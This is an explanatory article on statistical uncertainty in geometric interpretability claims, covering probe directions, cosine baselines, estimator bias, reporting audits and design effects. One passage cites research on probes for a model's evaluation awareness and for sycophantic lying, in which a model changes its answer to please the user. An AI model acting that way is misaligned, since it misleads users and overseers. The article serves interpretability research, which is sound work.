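# Uncertainty quantification for geometric claims in interpretability research

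## What a geometric claim is and why it can be wrong by chance

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks. Many of its results are geometric claims, which are statements about directions, angles, distances, dimension or shape in the space where a network's internal numbers lie. Researchers report, for example, that correct and incorrect code differ along one direction, that the seven days of the week sit on a circle, or that two separately trained models arrange the same pictures similarly. Each claim is based on a finite set of inputs, usually fed to one trained model. With other inputs, the numbers would have been different, sometimes enough to change the conclusion.

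### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. An activation commonly has 4,096 numbers, which makes it a point in a 4,096-dimensional space called the layer's representation space. The coordinates aren't labeled, so researchers have to work out which arrangements of points correspond to which meanings.

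One tool for this is the probe, a simple model that predicts some property of an input from its activation. The researcher gathers inputs with known labels, records their activations and fits a linear rule, with one weight per coordinate and a threshold. The weights form a vector, which researchers often treat as "the direction" of the concept. Accuracy on the inputs used for fitting means little, because when there are fewer inputs than coordinates, some linear rule can nearly always classify them all correctly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore need to test the probe on inputs they didn't use to fit it.

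A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary that it learns. SAEs are motivated by superposition, the hypothesis that a model has many more features to represent than it has neurons and, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains, packs them in as overlapping directions. SAEs also rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) describe in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* as the view that each activation is a sparse sum of almost-orthogonal direction vectors, which reflect the presence or absence of features. The learned dictionary depends partly on the seed of the training run.

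### Five kinds of geometric claim

The simplest geometric claim is that a concept is a direction. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes the usual way to find that direction. Researchers start with pairs of inputs that differ in the concept. They then either subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, or take the direction along which the pair differences vary most. A new input's score is its projection, meaning how far its activation lies along the direction. *From Stories to Features* (2026) uses the subtraction method on paired stories for 1,036 concepts.

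A concept can have more than one candidate direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) separates the filter, the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, from the pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. A linear probe finds the filter and a difference of means finds the pattern. The two differ when noise is stronger along some directions than others, because a good readout gives less weight to the noisy ones. On the image benchmark Waterbirds, results improved steadily as the direction moved from filter towards pattern. Two researchers can therefore report different directions for the same concept without either making a mistake.

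An angle claim is a claim that two directions are orthogonal or aligned. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) used 200 pairs of prompts per state to train probes for six internal states, including awareness of being evaluated, perceived risk and the expertise of the audience. Across five models, no cosine between two probe directions exceeded 0.25 in absolute value, and the average stayed below 0.06. They took this as "confirming structural independence".

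A concept with many values may instead lie on a curve or a loop. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) averages the activations for each weekday and joins the seven averages with a spline, a smooth curve that here closes into a ring because the week repeats. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, built the ring in the same way, mainly in the model Llama-3.1-8B, and found very little represented between the days. Small changes to an activation had the least effect on later layers near the seven averages and much more between them. Mentioning a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, where neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. The seven averages do lie in calendar order around a rough circle, but the continuous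 stretches between them seem to come from the spline.

Modell and colleagues found something similar for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, where the same points supported the claim that the years lie in order on a curve but not the claim that they are evenly spaced along it. Position along the curve had a rank correlation of 0.97 with calendar order. Distance along the curve did not match the number of years elapsed, and fitted well (a correlation of 0.99) only after they switched to a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019.

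Dimension claims are about how many independent ways the activations vary. Intrinsic dimension is, roughly, how many numbers it takes to locate a point on the surface where the activations lie. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) puts its peak at about 19 to 22 in six models whose activations have between 768 and 2,048 coordinates. Other measures count the directions that carry substantial variance, and *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) warns that they need not agree with intrinsic dimension. For example, a circle drawn on paper has intrinsic dimension 1 but spreads over 2 linear dimensions. In a language model, every token has its own activation, so researchers also have to choose which activations to include. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) suggests the last token as a reasonable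 representative, because its activation can draw on everything before it.

Another kind of geometric claim is that two models share a geometry. The best-known example is the Platonic representation hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge towards a shared representation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) defends a narrower version, in which relational structure (such as which inputs are neighbours) converges more than metric geometry (the quantitative relations among inputs). Earlier comparisons had used local scores for neighbourhoods and global scores for distances, so they changed both the scale and the property being compared.

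### The statistical vocabulary, with 36 prompts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has found a direction for code correctness in earlier data and set the zero point halfway between correct and incorrect code. She runs 36 new prompts that contain correct code and projects each activation onto the direction. The projections have a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 3.0, so perhaps ten of the 36 fall below zero, on the side for incorrect code.

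She wants to know the average projection over all prompts of this kind, not just her 36. That population average is the estimand. The estimator is the rule she uses to guess it, here the sample average, and 1.8 is the resulting estimate. She would get a different estimate from 36 new prompts. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over such repeats. For an average of independently drawn prompts, it equals the standard deviation of the projections divided by the square root of the number of prompts, which here is 3.0/√36 = 0.5. The variance of the estimator is the square of the standard error, 0.25.

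Her 95% confidence interval extends two standard errors either side of her average, from about 0.8 to 2.8. The 95% is a property of the procedure, meaning that if she repeated the study many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the estimand. A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the estimand is zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting an average at least as far from zero as hers. Her average is 3.6 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure the size of the effect.

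Bias is a different kind of error, which the standard error does not measure. An estimator is biased if its average over many repeats differs from the estimand. Suppose the researcher had no direction in advance and used the average of her own 36 activations as the direction. Suppose also that these activations are pure noise, with 4,096 independent coordinates that each have mean 0 and standard deviation 3.0. The population average of the projection is then 0 for any direction. But the average of 36 such noise vectors has a length of about 3.0 × √(4,096/36) = 32, and the mean projection of the 36 prompts on that direction equals this length exactly. The individual projections still have a standard deviation of about 3, so her interval would run from about 31 to 33.

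An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the sample grows. The circular estimate above is consistent because the spurious length shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of prompts. At 3,600 prompts, the spurious length would still be 3.2. Consistency is worth having, but it doesn't establish whether a given sample is large enough.

Dimension estimates have a similar problem. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) analyses the participation ratio, a measure of dimension that is high when variance spreads evenly over many directions. If the true value γ is large and all inputs and neurons respond about equally strongly, the reciprocal of the naive estimate averages

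1/γ + 1/P + 1/Q,

where P is the number of inputs and Q the number of neurons in the sample. With a true dimension of 50, 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the naive answer comes out near 32. Here the bias runs downwards, so a researcher who uses few inputs will tend to find a low-dimensional representation whether or not there is one.

### Why high dimension misleads

In thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated vectors are close to perpendicular, though a right angle looks like a coincidence in two or three dimensions. If we fix one vector of length 1 and pick another of length 1 at random, the squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to 1. No coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine between the two vectors is the second one's coordinate along the first, so its typical size is 1/√d. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes such vectors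 as "almost always almost orthogonal".

| Number of dimensions d | Typical size of the cosine, 1/√d | Range that holds 95% of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| 768 | 0.036 | −0.07 to 0.07 |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

For 4,096 dimensions, the last row means that 95% of random pairs meet at an angle between 88.2° and 91.8°. Near-orthogonality is the default, so it doesn't need to be explained by what the directions mean.

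This table makes the near-orthogonality of Li and colleagues' six probe directions less impressive. Their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, has 1,024 coordinates. The fifteen cosines they list for it have a root mean square of 0.042, against 0.031 for random directions, and the largest is 0.07. Two of the six probes had learned almost nothing. Even at their best layers, the intentionality probe reached an accuracy of 0.50 and the audience expertise probe 0.55, where guessing gives 0.50. They were tested on a fifth of the 400 examples, so the standard error is about 0.06. A weight vector fitted to noise will be nearly orthogonal to the other directions, so these cosines cannot confirm that the model represents the six states separately.

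The evidence from the 14-billion-parameter model is better, since all six probes there reach at least 0.80. But the 0.25 between evaluation awareness and intentionality in that model needs explaining, because it is about 18 times the typical size for random pairs in the model's 5,120 dimensions. The choice between filter and pattern also matters here, because the filters are close to orthogonal and the patterns apparently are not. When Li and colleagues looked at the raw differences of means, a single component accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance, which they attribute to a shared signal that the prompt has been modified.

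*Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (2026) uses a cosine of −0.04 in a Llama model as evidence that a context about riding a desert animal in Egypt produces a direction distinct from the one for "desert". The two estimated directions do differ, but this is weaker evidence that the true directions differ, because noise in either estimate pulls the cosine towards zero. For example, two estimates of the same direction have a cosine of only about 0.5 if each is the sum of the signal and independent noise of equal length. The evidence is stronger because both directions also sorted held-out objects well, which pure noise would not do.

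A tiny overlap can also be larger than chance. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split the activations of words in six language models into a part for the word itself and a part for its grammatical class. Projecting the word part onto the class direction preserved only 0.3% to 0.7% of its squared length, but this was 3.9 to 13.0 times the chance level, estimated from two hundred random subspaces of the same rank. Most readers would call the two parts orthogonal, and they are separate for practical purposes, since removing the class direction leaves more than 99% of the word part intact. But "orthogonal" is slightly inaccurate as a description of how the models organise language, because the overlap is reliably above chance.

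The 1/√d rule assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is not true in real networks. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a quantum-computing paper with a result that applies generally, replaces d with an effective dimension, which is small when a few directions carry most of the variance. If the effective dimension is 100, cosines of 0.1 commonly occur by chance, however many coordinates there are. The problem can be worse in raw activations. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found a few coordinates so large that they dominated the cosine, and pairs from the same recording scored about the same as pairs from different recordings.

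An untrained network can be a more realistic baseline than random vectors. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.09 to 0.12 between the directions of different concepts in trained image encoders. That would probably count as a failure of orthogonality if the baseline were random vectors. But the similarity was 0.32 in a randomly initialised encoder, so training seems to have made the directions closer to orthogonal.

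### Latent-position statistics

Much of this work tries to recover something hidden from noisy observations, a problem studied in latent-position statistics. In a latent-position model, each item has an unobserved coordinate vector, its latent position, which determines the distribution of whatever a researcher observes about the item. The observations might be links in a network, as in the random dot product graph, or rows of a table of measurements. Researchers in this field study when the positions can be recovered, and how precisely for a given amount of data. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, treats probing similarly, modeling an activation as the sum of an unknown function of the concept's value and an unknown contribution from everything else. Modell first works out how to identify the function given the whole population, and then how to estimate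 it from a finite sample, such as 29,503 songs, films and books with their release dates. The features that make up the function can be determined only up to a rotation, a limit typical of the field. Rotating all the latent positions together leaves every dot product between them unchanged, so observations that depend only on dot products can determine the distances and angles among the items but not their individual coordinates.

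## How often interpretability papers report uncertainty

It is unclear how many interpretability researchers report uncertainty, though they can usually find a suitable method in a statistics textbook. There seems to be no count for geometric claims in particular. The closest evidence is an evaluation of 30 research outputs and an audit of how papers support causal claims. Both cover mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal components.

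### Statistical significance in 30 research outputs

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) introduces an AI evaluator that reads a research report, inspects its code and data, and runs the code. The paper tests the evaluator on 30 outputs in three groups of ten. In the first group, an AI research agent replicated known results, such as how GPT-2 identifies who receives an object in a sentence. In the second, the agent investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The third group was code repositories that human researchers published with their papers, on topics such as where a model stores facts and how a chess network refines its evaluation of a position.

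The evaluator marked each output pass or fail on a list of items. To pass the item on statistical significance, an output had to give error bars, confidence intervals or tests for the key results behind its main claims, and explain what variability they captured. The evaluator judged each output three times, and Bai and colleagues counted a pass only if all three verdicts were passes. Under that rule, 24 of the 30 outputs (80%) failed. A majority vote gave the same rate. Only two outputs failed for relying on negligible effects.

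The 80% failure rate combines two groups with very different results. All 20 outputs from the AI agent failed, compared with four of the ten human-written repositories. The 80% therefore mostly reflects one AI agent rather than interpretability papers in general. The 20 agent outputs are also less informative than 20 separate studies would be, because they come from a single set-up. Other agents, or the same agent with different instructions, might have reported intervals.

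Ten repositories are too few to estimate the failure rate for human researchers precisely. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 74%. But Bai and colleagues chose them non-randomly, and they include some of the best-known work in the field. Researchers who publish usable code may also be more careful than average, in which case the typical paper does worse than these ten.

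The verdicts look fairly reliable. Three human experts who helped write the study applied the same checklist, with one expert for each output. They agreed with the evaluator on 86.4% of judgments for the replications and 80.5% for each of the other two groups. On the consistency items, which include statistical significance, agreement was mostly between 90% and 100%. Raw agreement can be high by chance when most outputs fail, since two judges who each failed 80% of outputs at random would agree 68% of the time. But 90% is well above that, and it is easy to see whether a report contains an error bar.

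Another failure in the study shows why intervals would help. In a replication about acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66, and the evaluator got 0.72 when it repeated the analysis. The checklist allowed a deviation of 5%, so this counted as a failure to reproduce the result. The agent was at fault for using only the first 20 examples without saying so. But a correlation of 0.66 from 20 independent examples has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.31 to 0.85, so the two numbers don't conflict. A fixed tolerance of 5% is too strict for a correlation from 20 examples and would be too loose for one from 20,000.

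The item on statistical significance also covers any key result, geometric or not. At least two of the ten human-written repositories concern geometry or something close to it. One studies whether concept vectors can be added and subtracted, and another tests whether a model decodes relations, such as a country and its capital, through approximately linear maps. Such a repository could pass this item with error bars on a model's accuracy but none on the angles and distances it reports.

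### Unstated assumptions and results that don't compare

A confidence interval doesn't cover uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited data. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it. The coordinates in a latent-position model, for example, are identified only up to a rotation. Whether a quantity is identified depends on assumptions, which researchers often cannot test with the data.

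*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined whether interpretability papers state such assumptions when they make causal claims. If a researcher turns on one SAE feature and the model's behaviour changes, the feature's direction affects the output. To conclude that the feature is one of the model's own units, the researcher must also assume that the SAE recovered the model's own set of directions rather than another set that describes the activations equally well. Lin and Liu also cite earlier work in which researchers intervened along the direction that seemed to carry a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. Those researchers got the same change from an orthogonal direction in the same subspace, so the intervention hadn't shown which direction the model uses.

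For the first of their two audits, Lin and Liu selected ten papers to cover four families of methods, and one coder examined them. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed the assumptions in part, and four did not state them explicitly. Five papers treated a validation score, such as a measure of how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's output, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions. Three others did this partially, with caveats. The remaining two kept validation and identification separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

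In the second audit, two coders independently classified 30 papers and again found none with a section dedicated to assumptions. This is weak evidence, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, type of method, venue and year, and an abstract would not be expected to contain such a section. The coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substituted a validation score for them. Depending on the rule for settling disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers made that substitution.

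The evidence about main texts therefore rests on ten papers and one coder. Even if the ten papers were a random sample, finding no such section in any of them would be compatible with up to 26% of papers having one. Lin and Liu say they don't estimate prevalence, but their audit makes it plausible that the omission is common, since it appeared in all four families of methods. They did not record whether papers gave standard errors or intervals, which a paper can do whether or not it lists its assumptions, so the audit doesn't show how often papers report sampling error.

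The remedy Lin and Liu propose would also suit geometric claims. Authors would state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy it rests on, and number the assumptions in the main text. They would also test at least one assumption or say what evidence would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could turn into boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for substance.

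Differences in method can also make results impossible to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared directly because of their experimental methods. Error bars would probably not have settled the dispute, because it arose from how the two teams set up their experiments rather than how much data they had.

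Lan and colleagues want the field to make its experiments easier to audit. They propose a public platform where researchers collect replications, negative results and criticism after a paper comes out, guidelines based on those discussions, and a system that tracks which evidence each claim depends on. Some of their example guidelines apply directly to geometry. One is to run the method on random models or scrambled labels and check that the result gets worse. Another is to evaluate on random or full slices of the data, to avoid cherry-picking. They don't count how many papers fall short of these guidelines, but support their case with argument and examples, of which the two conflicting studies are the most striking.

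### Three papers on continuous concepts

None of these studies examines geometric claims separately, but a few geometric papers can at least illustrate the gaps in reporting. The introduction to Modell's paper on probing cites ten papers from 2025 and 2026 on how models represent continuous concepts such as time, colour and emotion. The table below covers three of them.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024; published at a conference in 2025, the date Modell gives), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to search two language models for features that need more than one dimension, and reported circles for days, months and years. Modell and colleagues asked whether distances along such curves match distances between the concept's values. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*,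 reported that 100 hues lie on a loop with the greens bunched together in three models that take both images and text, and that the models' geometries are nearly identical.

| Question about the geometric claim | Engels and colleagues | Modell and colleagues | Savietto and colleagues | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An interval or standard error on the geometric quantity itself? | No | No | No | 0 of 3 |
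| A null model? | No | No | No | 0 of 3 |
| More than one training run of the same model, dictionary or probe? | None in the main text | No | None in the main text | 0 of 3 |
| The same claim on more than one dataset? | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| A correction for searching over layers or features? | No | No | No, but the layer was fixed | 0 of 3 |

These scores describe three papers and cannot be generalized to the other seven or to the field. The three were not chosen at random, and they are not fully independent, because Modell and colleagues took their data on years from the analysis by Engels and colleagues. Even if the papers had been chosen at random, a score of 0 out of 3 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 63%.

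All three papers give their geometric results as single numbers, without intervals. Modell and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between distance along the loop of calendar dates and distance in days. Savietto and colleagues report correlations of 0.93, 0.94 and 0.98 between pairs of models. Intervals for some of these quantities would take little extra work. For example, Savietto and colleagues computed a vector for "red square" by averaging over images with the square in 81 positions, so they could resample the positions and measure how much the angles between vectors vary. Their hue vectors come from squares in the centre of the image, so an interval that accounted for position would need new images.

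Uncertainty in a distance along a curve is harder to quantify. Modell and colleagues estimated these distances by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links. They warn that one false link can act as a short circuit and cause enormous errors, and that researchers often have to prune the links by hand. A standard confidence interval for a correlation would leave out this error.

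**Null models.** The correlations between vision models show why a high correlation needs a baseline. Savietto and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between every pair of concept vectors within each model, then correlated these similarities across models. Suppose similarity falls with the angle between two hues as a cosine curve on one idealised loop of evenly spaced hues, and in a straight line on another. The two sets of similarities then have a correlation of 0.99 across all pairs. Two models can therefore score above 0.93 because both place neighbouring hues close together, even if the finer shapes of their loops differ. The reported correlations are better evidence for a shared order of hues than for nearly identical geometries. A suitable null model would keep the order of hues and vary the rest of the geometry.

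A missing control also weakens one of the results on weekdays. Engels and colleagues plotted activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and saw them shift towards the expected neighbouring day. They took this as a sign that the model, Mistral 7B, represents points between the days. But when Gupta and colleagues tested Llama, irrelevant phrases had about as large an effect as clock times. The directions of the shifts in Mistral are still some evidence, but the plot doesn't include irrelevant phrases, so readers can't tell how large a shift those would cause.

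Engels and colleagues found circles for days and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and Savietto and colleagues used three models. Finding a shape in several models is good evidence that it isn't a quirk of one network. But these models differ in size, training data and design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the variation from the random seed. It also doesn't show how much an angle or a loop would change if someone retrained the SAE on the same model.

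**Datasets.** The one "yes" in the table is fairly strong. Engels and colleagues found a plane for the days of the week in Mistral 7B by grouping similar SAE directions. They then projected activations from separate prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", into that plane, and the days again formed a circle. Because they fixed the plane in advance, they could not pick whichever view of the new data looked most circular.

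However, all of those prompts share one template. Gupta and colleagues, whose paper is not among the ten, varied the wording more. To study uncertainty between two weekdays, they wrote 6,720 prompts of the form "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They then added five families of prompts that expressed the uncertainty in other ways, such as percentages, odds and either/or phrases. This guards against a result that depends on one phrasing, although the study still covers only one trained model.

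A researcher who looks in enough places will eventually find an impressive shape by chance. Engels and colleagues grouped the SAE directions for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and viewed each cluster in up to four planes. Their figure shows the planes with the clearest circles. They picked out the clusters for days, months and years by eye, then scored all 1,000 clusters on how hard they are to split into simpler features. The three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, or 8th, 105th and 12th when the same scores were combined differently.

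Engels and colleagues did not calculate how likely these ranks were to occur by chance. Three clusters picked at random would all land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 tries, and in the top 105 about once in 900, so the three clusters stand out on both rankings. But the score doesn't measure whether a cluster is circular, and most of the clusters that outrank the circles have no clear interpretation. Engels and colleagues say they don't know why they found so few interpretable examples.

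The calendar order of the points is better evidence for a circle. Seven points placed at random around a centre have a 1 in 360 chance of falling in weekday order, in either direction. Looking at four planes raises the chance to at most 1 in 90, which is small but not negligible. For twelve months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million for a single plane, so no plausible amount of searching could explain the order. A formal correction for searching would therefore matter little for the months and somewhat more for the days.

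Researchers can also search over definitions. Modell and colleagues openly switched to a logarithmic scale for the years, and they had a reason to count back from 2019, the year GPT-2 was released. But they switched after seeing the ordinary scale fail, so the correlation of 0.99 partly reflects that choice. It would be fairer to fix the logarithmic scale beforehand and test it on new data.

### What the NeurIPS checklist covers

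NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist with each submission. One question is whether the paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors can answer yes if they report this for the experiments that support their main claims, and they should say what kind of variability the error bars capture. Bai and colleagues used a very similar item and note that leading conferences have one like it.

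An author can honestly answer "yes" without having reported uncertainty for the geometry, because most geometric papers also report other kinds of results. For example, Engels and colleagues tested whether the models use the circles by moving an activation from one day's position to another's and measuring how far the model's answer changed. Their plot of this effect has 96% error bars. An author could reasonably answer "yes" because of that plot, since the experiment supports a main claim of the paper. But the bars show uncertainty in the effect of the intervention, not in how round the circle is, how evenly the days are spaced, or how much the plane would tilt with other prompts.

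The same could happen with Savietto and colleagues, who replaced one colour's direction with another's and checked whether the model then reported the new colour. Their most stable method worked in 84.7% of 300 attempts on the model Qwen. A simple interval would run from about 81% to 89%, though it would be somewhat too narrow if attempts on the same photograph tend to succeed or fail together, because there were only 60 photographs. Adding this interval would take a minute and would justify a "yes" for the steering result, but the hue loop and the correlations between models would still have no interval.

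Error bars on the right quantity can also capture the wrong variation. Suppose a researcher computes the angle between two SAE features and resamples the prompts to get an interval. If the researcher uses the same SAE throughout, the interval leaves out any change from retraining it, which may be larger than the change from new prompts. The checklist does help here, because authors should state the source of variability, so readers can see what they held fixed.

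Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a study a false sense of rigour. A single yes/no question about a whole paper encourages this. Reviewers of geometric work would learn more by asking whether each reported angle, distance or shape has an uncertainty interval, and what was resampled to compute it.

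## Deciding what is being estimated and what could have varied

The claim determines what to resample. Before computing an interval, a researcher has to define the estimand (the exact quantity of interest), the population it describes, and the sampling unit, which is what a repeat of the study would sample anew, such as a prompt, a template or a training run. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interpretability papers often leave the estimand implicit.

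### One claim, three estimands

A truth direction in a language model is a direction along which the activations of true statements separate from those of false ones. The claim that a model has one can mean at least three things.

| The claim is about | Estimand | What a repeat of the study would redraw |
|---|---|---|
| This model on these prompts | The direction computed from exactly these statements | Nothing |
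| This model on any such prompts | The direction that unlimited statements of this kind would give | Statements, and perhaps templates and tasks |
| Any model trained this way | Something comparable across models, such as how well the best direction separates true from false | Training runs, as well as statements |

A claim about these prompts alone needs no interval, because anyone who repeats the calculation with the same statements and model gets the same vector, apart from rounding. Such a claim is also of limited use, since the researcher already knows which of these statements are true.

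A claim about "any such prompts" depends heavily on what counts as such a prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on 1,116 statements about cities, all of the form "The city of Paris is in France." They then put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new directions were almost orthogonal to the old ones, but different wordings of the instruction gave closely aligned directions. So it is probably safe to generalise across ways of asking the model to judge a statement, but not from bare statements to statements preceded by such a request.

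The results also depend on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes classified the plain statements almost perfectly but misclassified nearly all negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The estimand therefore has to specify a layer and a prompt format as well as a concept.

Researchers disagree about whether one truth direction serves many tasks, and part of the disagreement is about what is being estimated. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained probes on seven question datasets to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5, and most probes did much worse on other datasets. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that, across five models, most cosines between correctness directions for three tasks were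 below 0.17 in absolute value. Noise in the estimate of either direction also pulls a cosine towards zero, so the probes' failure to transfer is stronger evidence against a shared direction than the low cosines are.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) also found that probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth, such as facts and logic, failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all the domains together worked well on every one.

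These results are compatible. Azizian and colleagues mostly asked whether a direction learned on some tasks works on a new task. The sampling unit for that question is the task, and they had seven. The joint probe shows that one direction can work for every domain in its training data. The sampling unit for that result is the statement, and we can't infer from it how the probe would do on a new kind of lie. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on all seven datasets, it too fell only slightly short of the specialised probes.

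A claim about any model trained this way needs an estimand that can be compared across models. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so averaging their truth directions would be meaningless. Even among comparable quantities, some vary much more than others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that look at the previous token. He compared nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. The heads emerged at about the same point in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but not always in the same layer. The sample for each model size is nine runs, regardless of how many sentences he tests them on.

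### Four ways for a finding to be wrong

An interval accounts for only some of the ways a finding can fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes four. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a brain scanner seemed to detect social emotions in a dead salmon, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of brain locations tested.

Estimation error means that the result would have changed with another seed, dataset or setting, or that the researcher made many comparisons without correcting for them. Intervals are designed to measure the first kind of error, as long as the researcher resamples whatever could have varied.

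Misspecification means that even the best fit of the assumed form is poor. Suppose a researcher assumes that a language model's representations of the weekdays lie along a straight line when they lie around a circle. She can still estimate the best line, and with enough prompts her interval for its direction will be very narrow. To address this, she can report how badly the best line fits, which is also an estimate and can have its own interval.

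Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a tiny network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A, one with only B, and one with both all reproduce the output perfectly. More inputs would never separate them, so an analysis based only on inputs and outputs should report all three. Intervening on the nodes can separate them. If we force A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1 but the B-only circuit outputs 0, which rules that circuit out. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the A-only circuit.

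Angles between probes can have a similar problem. If activations never vary along some direction, a probe's weight along it doesn't affect the predictions, so no amount of data can determine it. The angle between two probes still depends on such weights. Fitting procedures often push these weights towards zero, which makes the angle look stable when the researcher resamples the prompts.

Ying and colleagues had a milder version of this, because their activations had 8,192 coordinates but an effective dimension below 100. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's domain. A cosine that weights directions by how much the test data vary along them explained 98%. Two probes can therefore have an ordinary cosine near zero and still classify data similarly.

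The remaining failure is estimating a quantity that does not match the claim. Typically, a researcher uses a probe to decode a concept from the activations and concludes that the network uses it. Joshi and colleagues treat these as two different estimands, since the second concerns what would happen if someone changed the activations. Ying and colleagues show that the answers can differ. Their domain-general direction separated truth from falsehood in every domain, but pushing activations along it slightly worsened the model's performance, which even a narrow interval on the probe's accuracy could not have revealed.

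*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that null models catch many such mismatches. For example, if a probe for sentiment does about as well on a randomly initialised network as on the trained one, its accuracy is poor evidence that training created the structure. The paper exempts exploratory work from these demands, which seems right as long as the researcher presents the result as a hypothesis.

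### Why 2,000 prompts can be worth 65

Researchers usually produce thousands of prompts by filling names into a few templates or asking a model for paraphrases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that responses to prompts from the same template or set of paraphrases tend to be correlated, so they provide less information than responses to the same number of independent prompts.

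The standard correction is the design effect. Suppose a researcher averages some score over n prompts, with m prompts from each template. Each score has variance σ², and two scores from the same template have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

because each prompt contributes its own variance plus its covariance with the m − 1 others from its template. The second factor is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative:

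n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 2,000 prompts from 20 templates, m is 100. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, and the effective sample size is 2,000/30.7, or about 65. The correct standard error is 5.5 times the one that treats the prompts as independent. The next table keeps ρ at 0.3 and varies the design.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective sample size |
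|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 65 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 67 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 127 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 541 |

With 20 templates and a within-template correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size can't exceed 20/0.3, or about 67. Writing a hundred times as many prompts from the same templates would add almost nothing to it, but spreading the original 2,000 prompts over more templates would increase it a lot.

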